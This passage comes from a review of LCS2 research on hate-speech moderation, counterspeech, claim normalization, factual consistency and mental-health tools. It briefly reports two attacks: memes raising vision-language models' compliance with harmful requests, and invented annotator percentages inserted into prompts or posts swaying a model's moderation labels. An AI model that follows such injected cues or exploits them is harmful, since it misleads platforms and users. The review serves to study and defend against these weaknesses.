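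GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are no longer the leading models, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems detect hateful memes. In an independent study, *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested a different weakness, whether models comply with harmful requests accompanied by a meme. Adding the meme raised the share of harmful responses from 18% to 51% in the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and from 2% to 9% in the 32-billion-parameter version.

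### How context changes a model's verdict

All these scores treat the human label as correct, but people disagree about what is hateful. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could stand in for different groups of annotators. They tested GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters. Many of the tests used 1,580 English posts that people in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had labelled separately.

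Adding a sentence saying which country a statement came from brought FlanT5's labels closer to those of annotators from all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed less with annotators from South Africa and Singapore than with those from the other three. Naming the language of posts in Arabic, French, German and Hindi also improved GPT-3.5's agreement with human labels. Platforms often know a post's language and rough location, so they could easily add this information.

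Personas were less dependable. GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of posts hateful when told to suppose it was a man, 54% for a woman and 58% for a non-binary person. It labelled 56% hateful for a white persona and 64% for a Black one. The wording of the prompt could matter far more than the identity. When told that a person from some group had already judged the post "non-hateful", FlanT5 labelled at most 3% of posts hateful, whatever the group.

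These results show that a persona changes the labels, but not that the new labels match those the group would give. Masud and colleagues had no separate labels from groups such as Black or non-binary annotators, so they compared every persona with the same majority label. GPT-3.5 may have been reproducing a stereotype of how a group reacts, and a platform that used such personas in place of people from that group could not tell whether this was happening.

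In the last experiment, the prompt gave a made-up percentage of annotators who had called the post hateful. Both models changed their labels in line with it, and the labels produced under two different percentages agreed less the further apart those percentages were. Organised false flagging could therefore mislead a moderation system that passes user reports to a model. A writer might also try to influence the label by putting invented statistics in the post.

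Masud and colleagues advise moderators to include location and language, leave out unchecked numbers, and mask any that appear in a post. They conclude that a model should assist human moderators, not replace them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to influence, but a platform can easily repeat these tests on whatever model it uses.

### Writing a reply

Counterspeech answers a hateful post instead of removing it, which avoids some of the arguments about censorship. LCS2's work on generating counterspeech assumes that one hateful post can deserve several kinds of reply. In 2023, Chakraborty and others published *IntentCONAN*, a dataset of replies sorted by five intents: informative, denouncing, questioning, positive and humorous.

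Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) dropped humour, which tended to produce vague or offensive replies, and collected one reply of each remaining kind for each of 3,488 hateful statements. They used these 13,952 replies to train CoARL, which they describe in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation*. Someone answering the Northtown post might give an informative reply by explaining why the market is struggling, or a questioning one by asking for the writer's evidence.

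CoARL's training has three phases. The model first learns to explain offensive statements, including their target, intent and likely emotional effect. It then learns to write a reply with a requested intent. In the last phase, reinforcement learning rewards replies that three other AI models score highly, so no person has to rate them. The reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- (1 − P)/2, where P runs from −1 for a reply that opposes the hateful statement to 1 for one that supports it;
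- the quality of the argument;
- 1 minus the toxicity of the reply.

This last phase cut average toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067. CoARL's replies had the requested intent 94% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-3.5 with worked examples. GPT-3.5 did better on toxicity (0.043) and argument quality (0.914 against 0.824). Applying CoARL's own reward formula to each system's average test scores gives about 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for CoARL, so a general model with no special training did slightly better at what CoARL's last phase was meant to improve. The paper's GPT-4 results are identical to GPT-3.5's in every column, which is almost certainly an error.

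CoARL did better with human judges. A panel of 35 people from language processing and social science preferred its replies to ChatGPT's in 56% to 62% of comparisons on four measures of quality, and in 74% on how well they matched the intent.

The group's newest system, FIRE, bases its approach on the kind of hate in the post, since evidence is a suitable reply to a false statistic but not to a post that calls people vermin. Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) present it in *Counter with Evidence!*, with a dataset of 4,784 hateful posts and replies. They distinguish misinformation, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language and "non-factual" hate, such as expressions of disgust.

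FIRE first compares a new post with labelled examples in its memory and retrieves those from the closest category. If the nearest examples come from different categories, it retrieves some from the two most likely. A small language model uses them to identify the post's target and category, explain its choice and write a search query. FIRE searches the web only if the category is misinformation, stereotypes or conspiracy theories. A second small model then writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any evidence. Each model has 1.7 billion parameters, and neither receives extra training for the task. Because they run one after the other, they need about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 16 for a single model of 8 billion parameters.

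Nath and colleagues measured factuality by having another model check whether each reply's claims agreed with evidence in the dataset. FIRE scored 0.969, and the best competitor, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the task, scored 0.810. They report a gain of about 12%, but these scores give nearly 20%. Without web search, which the Qwen model didn't have, FIRE scored 0.832, so most of its lead comes from the search.

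The analyst also made a large difference. FIRE both identified the right category and used a suitable kind of reply in 70% of cases, but in only 51% without the analyst. The best competitor did so in 63%. Thirty raters preferred FIRE's replies to those of a trained eight-billion-parameter Llama model in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and to CoARL's in at least 96%. Nath and colleagues did not compare FIRE with any commercial model, although GPT-3.5 had beaten CoARL on several measures two years earlier.

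### Effects on real users

None of these studies measured whether a rewrite or reply changed what real platform users did next. The raters for CoARL and FIRE judged replies to hateful posts that they had not written or been targeted by. A reply they found convincing could still provoke the person who wrote the post. Hengle and colleagues and Nath and colleagues both acknowledge that they did not test for escalation.

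*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of research across several fields, found that counterspeech reduced further hate in some studies and encouraged it in others. The outcome depended on who was speaking, whom the hate targeted and which strategy the reply used. Nath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gennaro and colleagues, who found that asking users to take the perspective of a minority group reduced hate speech on social media. FIRE uses a different strategy, emphasizing evidence, so that result doesn't carry over to it.

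Other researchers have started to account for how the writer of a hateful comment reacts to a reply. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) criticises earlier generators for ignoring how the conversation turns out. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) examines real Reddit exchanges to predict whether the writer will respond with more hate or something milder. LCS2 could use such a predictor to screen FIRE's replies, but only a trial on a live platform would show whether the replies that pass do any good.

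## Fact-checking and mental-health counselling

FIRE must identify what to search for before it can answer misinformation with evidence. Human fact-checkers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a false post often surrounds its claim with greetings, anecdotes and hashtags. LCS2 has worked on three steps for extracting the claim. In 2021 it published LESA, which detects whether a text makes a claim. In 2022 it worked on finding the exact words that state the claim. The third step, claim normalization, reduces the post to one sentence that a fact-checker can test.

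### From a post to a testable claim

*From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced claim normalization. One of its test posts, from the pandemic, claims that a former student from Mumbai has found a home remedy for COVID-19 and that the "WOH" has approved it. Taking pepper powder, honey and ginger juice for five days supposedly eliminates the effects of the virus "up to 100%". The post adds that the whole world is starting to take the remedy.

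A claim detector should flag this post, and a span finder should pick out the words about the ingredients and their effect. That passage still contains unnecessary details about teaspoons and doses. Professional fact-checkers summarized the claim as "Honey, Ginger, Black Pepper can cure Coronavirus".

Sundriyal and colleagues' method, CACN, is a prompt for text-davinci-003, the same OpenAI model that DaSLaM used as its solver. The prompt includes worked examples and tells the model to reason in stages:

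1. Find the central claim.
2. Decide whether anyone could verify it.
3. Judge how likely it is to be false, and whether it could do harm or matters to the public.
4. Decide whether it is worth checking, then write it as a short sentence.

For the remedy post, CACN kept the three ingredients and the "up to 100%" figure but left out the student, the doses and the good news. It also left out the claim of official approval, which a fact-checker could test just as easily. A system that returns one sentence per post will sometimes omit a second claim.

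The dataset has 6,388 posts, each paired with a short claim taken from a fact-checking organisation's review. It covers only English text, so it leaves out claims made in images and video. The table compares CACN with a plain prompt to the same GPT-3 model and with a BART model trained on the dataset. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences and BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, both out of 100. Five people also rated 50 of the claims from 1 to 5.

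| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Relevance | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 31.9 | 86.9 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| GPT-3, plain prompt | 30.3 | 88.9 | 4.03 | 4.26 |
| CACN | 34.3 | 89.0 | 4.17 | 4.34 |

Most of the improvement in the human ratings came from using GPT-3. The staged reasoning added at most 0.14 points on any of the five rated qualities. The paper reports a 1.15% gain in BERTScore over the best competitor, but the gain calculated from its own scores is 0.15%.

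BERTScore is a poor measure of accuracy on this task. Another post said that George Floyd and COVID-19 never existed. BART summarised this as "George Floyd died of COVID-19" and scored 90.3, while CACN stated the claim correctly and scored 91.0. On the remedy post, CACN's sentence was accurate but scored the lowest of the three systems.

Fact-checkers had already examined every post in the dataset. The results therefore don't show how CACN handles jokes or opinions, for which it might generate a claim that the post doesn't make. None of the three steps decides whether a claim is true. They would probably save reading time and help recognise when a new post repeats a rumour that has already been checked, but the experiments measured neither benefit. Other researchers have built on the method. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) combines an approach inspired by CACN with a step that retrieves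 relevant examples.

### Facts that change with the wording

A fact-checker who relies on a language model also has to deal with the model's own errors. In 2024, Chakraborty wrote a paper on factuality and fact-checking with Isabelle Augenstein and others, and worked on two tests of models' knowledge. Ashutosh Bajpai was lead author on one test and Prasoon Bajpai on the other.

Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, asked models to complete sentences about what came immediately before or after something else. One sentence begins by saying that the band Linkin Park released *Meteora* immediately after, and the model should add *Hybrid Theory*. The dataset has 10,144 such sentences on 66 topics, from album releases to Oscar winners, with eight wordings for each direction in time. The researchers measured three things:

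- factuality, which gives partial credit for a partly correct answer;
- consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that produced the same answer;
- consistent factuality, which gives credit only if every wording produced the same answer.

Six open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters had factuality scores of 1.0% to 3.6%, and none exceeded 1.5% on consistent factuality. GPT-J was the most consistent, at 65%, and the most accurate, at 3.6%, so the answers it repeated were mostly wrong.

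The format explains some of this, because these models continue text and "immediately after" could just as naturally be followed by "their world tour". But even when the researchers limited LLaMA-13B to words from the possible answers and gave it two worked examples, its consistent factuality reached only 3.5%.

Their proposed remedy, CoTSeLF, trains a model on two tasks at once. It completes sentences, and it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

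R = (1 − α)Rₜ + αR_c

where Rₜ is 1 for a correct completion, R_c is 1 for a correct judgement about meaning, and each is otherwise 0. Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues set α to 0.66, so recognising a paraphrase counted for about twice as much as getting the fact right.

On topics not seen in training, LLaMA-13B's factuality rose from 0.4% to 18.7% and its consistent factuality from 0% to 4.3%. The best earlier method reached 16.6% and 2.3%. Since the topics were new, the training probably improved the model's use of facts it had already learned rather than adding missing ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sentence format alone had already raised factuality to 11.5%. The paper gives 46 training topics and 26 test topics, which add up to 72, not 66, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

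A second version of the reward was supposed to penalise wrong answers more the further they were from the right date. The printed formula has no minus sign, so as written, it would give larger errors a higher reward. This version did slightly worse than the simple one.

The researchers also tested two commercial models on 100 sentences. GPT-4's factuality was 36% and Claude 3 Opus's was 20%, but the sample was too small to measure consistency. Both models are now well out of date, and current chatbots can look up facts such as a band's albums. Asking the same question in several wordings is still an easy way to expose an unreliable answer, though matching answers can still be wrong.

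### Questions with no settled answer

Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, tested whether models could recognise questions that can't be answered by looking something up because nobody knows the answer. The title refers to the American astrophysicist and broadcaster. The study follows up on the concern in *Thus Spake ChatGPT* about chatbots as science teachers, this time with a proper sample of 742 yes-or-no questions.

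Of these, 510 have settled answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them from Wikipedia summaries, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other 232 are open questions, mainly from lists of unsolved problems, and the correct response is to say there is no definite answer. The table shows the percentage that some of the 16 models got right.

| Model | Settled questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 49.8 | 60.8 |
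| Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 74.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-instruct | 78.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0 | 43.2 |

Guessing yes or no would get about half of the settled questions right, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds. After developers tuned them to follow instructions, both large Llama models became better at answering settled questions but much worse at identifying open ones. Tuning may have biased them toward definite answers, but the study didn't test this, and the smallest Llama-2 model changed in the opposite direction.

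The paper's text names Llama-3-70B as the best model on open questions, although its results table gives Llama-2-70B a higher score. But Llama-2-70B's score fell to 23.2% when the researchers sampled ten answers with more randomness and took the most common one.

The models were also poor at checking answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo both gave many incorrect explanations the top score for accuracy, and GPT-4 Turbo was the worse judge of its own explanations. SelfCheckGPT, which compares one answer with ten others from the same model, was no better at exposing the errors. It relies on variation between answers to detect errors, so it misses mistakes that a model makes every time, and GPT-J often repeated its mistakes in this way.

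People did better, but they still found many incorrect explanations convincing. Eight young men with graduate degrees in the relevant subjects rated how convincing GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were. They gave higher scores to the correct ones, but rated a considerable share of the incorrect ones above 3 out of 5.

The paper is inconsistent about whether seeing the model's final answer as well as its explanation helped people. According to the introduction, seeing the answer made them easier to deceive, but according to the results, they judged better with it. Each subject had only two raters, split between the two conditions, so any difference could be due to the raters themselves.

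These results describe models from 2024. Newer models know far more science, but that alone doesn't show that they are better at acknowledging when a question is unresolved. The test will also become outdated, because once somebody solves one of its problems, a model that gives the new answer will lose a mark.

People can also deliberately manipulate models into misleading others, as Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Large language models eroding science understanding* with a question about detecting gravitational waves. They argue that models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates the online material about them. This is more optimistic than Dutta and Chakraborty's view that rigorous statements are a small minority.

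### Summaries for clinicians

In counselling, a missing fact can matter more than a false one. LCS2's mental-health research covers session summaries, which go to a clinician who can correct them, as well as screening results and chatbot replies, which go straight to the person who needs help. The group's language-model experiments described here concern only the summaries.

*Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConSum, a system that summarizes counselling sessions. ConSum filters out irrelevant remarks with help from the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that clinicians use to assess depression. For example, if a patient says, "Sorry, the bus was late. I've hardly slept for two weeks," a useful summary would leave out the bus but mention the lack of sleep, which the PHQ-9 covers. ConSum also predicts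 what role each remaining remark plays in the session, then uses these remarks and their roles to guide the summary.

The PHQ-9 gives the filter a clinical but narrow basis, because a remark about panic attacks or heavy drinking could be essential and still match none of the nine questions. Srivastava and colleagues describe the PHQ-9 as one example of the knowledge such a system could use.

A larger study by Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, asked clinicians what they thought of model summaries. The researchers used 191 sessions from public sources such as YouTube and wrote three summaries of each, covering the patient's symptoms and history, what the patient revealed when encouraged to talk, and the therapist's reflections. They trained 11 open models, none with more than about seven billion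 parameters, and tested them on 39 sessions.

MentalLlama, a model adapted to mental-health text, had the most word overlap with the human summaries on all three parts. Some of the scores are impossible, so small differences between them deserve little trust. For example, MentalLlama has a ROUGE-L precision of 27.7 and a recall of 27.3 on symptoms and history, but an F1 score of 29.6, even though F1 is a kind of average of the other two and can't be higher than both.

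Five psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, each with more than ten years' experience, rated the best three models from 0 to 2. Mistral, a general-purpose model, scored highest or joint highest on every quality. It got 1.33 for how little effort its summaries took to read, but only 0.90 for how well they would work in a clinic. The clinicians found that the models mostly produced coherent accounts and handled medical histories fairly well. They also found serious faults:

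- At least one summary failed to identify a suicide risk.
- Summaries left out important history, including suicide risk and substance use.
- The models mixed the patient's history with the therapist's interpretation, which can cause legal trouble because courts may treat the history as the client's own evidence.
- They did not recognise which type of therapy the counsellor was using.

For each model, the clinicians saw no invented content in about three-quarters of the summaries and extensive invention in 5% to 11%. Adhikary and colleagues call this reliable, which seems generous for clinical notes. The measure also does not capture omissions, so a summary with no invented content can still leave out the suicide risk. The therapist who ran the session might notice the omission, but a colleague who takes over the case and reads only the summary would not.

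The study concludes that these models were not ready for clinical use. Larger models may well do better, but the same clinical review would have to show that they no longer miss risks. The sessions were also American, so the results may not apply in India, where LCS2 hopes such tools will be used.

### Screening and advice for patients

The laboratory's screening app, Here for You, is for students to use directly. Singh Sethi, Sarvanan and colleagues developed it with students at a university in Chennai, and describe it in *Co-Designed Mental Health Screening App (Here for You) for University Students* (2026). LCS2 announced the paper's acceptance in February 2026, although the journal's record for the preprint, *Here for You* (2025), gives the date as 16 October 2025.

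Students using the app fill in the DASS-21, a standard 21-question questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. The app does not use AI to assess them. They can also read material on exam pressure and family expectations, contact the university's counsellors, and close the app instantly if somebody walks in. Of the 30 students in the study, 27 used the instant-close feature.

Their questionnaire scores correlated strongly with the scales that clinicians used, at 0.82 for depression, 0.89 for anxiety and 0.97 for stress. The paper gives a range of 0.71 to 0.93 for the depression figure, but the usual calculation for 30 people gives a wider range of 0.65 to 0.91.

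A larger problem is that all 30 students already had a diagnosis. A screening tool has to separate people who need help from people who don't, and this study can't show how many healthy students the app would wrongly flag or how many ill ones it would miss. The average usability rating of 4.4 out of 5 also came from people who had helped to design or test the app.

The paper's account of emergencies is hard to follow too. It says the app collects no information that identifies a student, but also that a high-risk result triggers immediate contact from a clinician.

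Singh Sethi and colleagues distinguish their app from chatbots that assess risk without supervision. They cite a newspaper investigation into people who received harmful advice from such systems. The investigation is a good reason for caution, though it can't show how often harmful replies occur.

Some of the same researchers have proposed giving AI a much larger role. *SAHAY*, a 2025 proposal by Singh, Sethi and colleagues for suicide prevention in India, responds to a severe shortage of care. India has about 0.75 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, compared with a recommended 3. SAHAY would use language models to estimate a person's risk from social media posts, health records, wearable devices and short surveys. People at low risk would get AI support. Those at medium risk would speak to a counsellor through TeleMANAS, the national mental-health helpline, and those at high risk would see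 a mental-health professional.

The most dangerous error in this design is mistakenly labelling someone low-risk, because that person might then talk only to the AI. Singh and colleagues plan to pass uncertain cases to a human, but this protects people only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. There is reason to doubt this, because models gave definite answers to science questions that had none, and a counselling summary missed a suicide risk with no sign that anything was wrong. SAHAY is a plan with no trial results, so it provides no evidence about how safely a model would reply to someone in distress.

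LCS2 describes its Manashi project more cautiously, as multilingual AI that supports clinicians. The laboratory has not announced the topic or amount of the OpenAI grant that Chakraborty received in January 2026, so the grant could fund either kind of work. Individual awards range from $5,000 to $100,000, according to Opportunity Desk (2025).

The call for proposals, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), drew more than 1,000 applications for up to $2 million. OpenAI says it has trained its models to respond better to people in distress and wants outside research to inform its safety work. It suggests projects such as studies of how symptoms appear in a particular culture and of slang that automatic detectors miss. SAHAY would need both kinds of study before anyone could trust it to decide who is at low risk.
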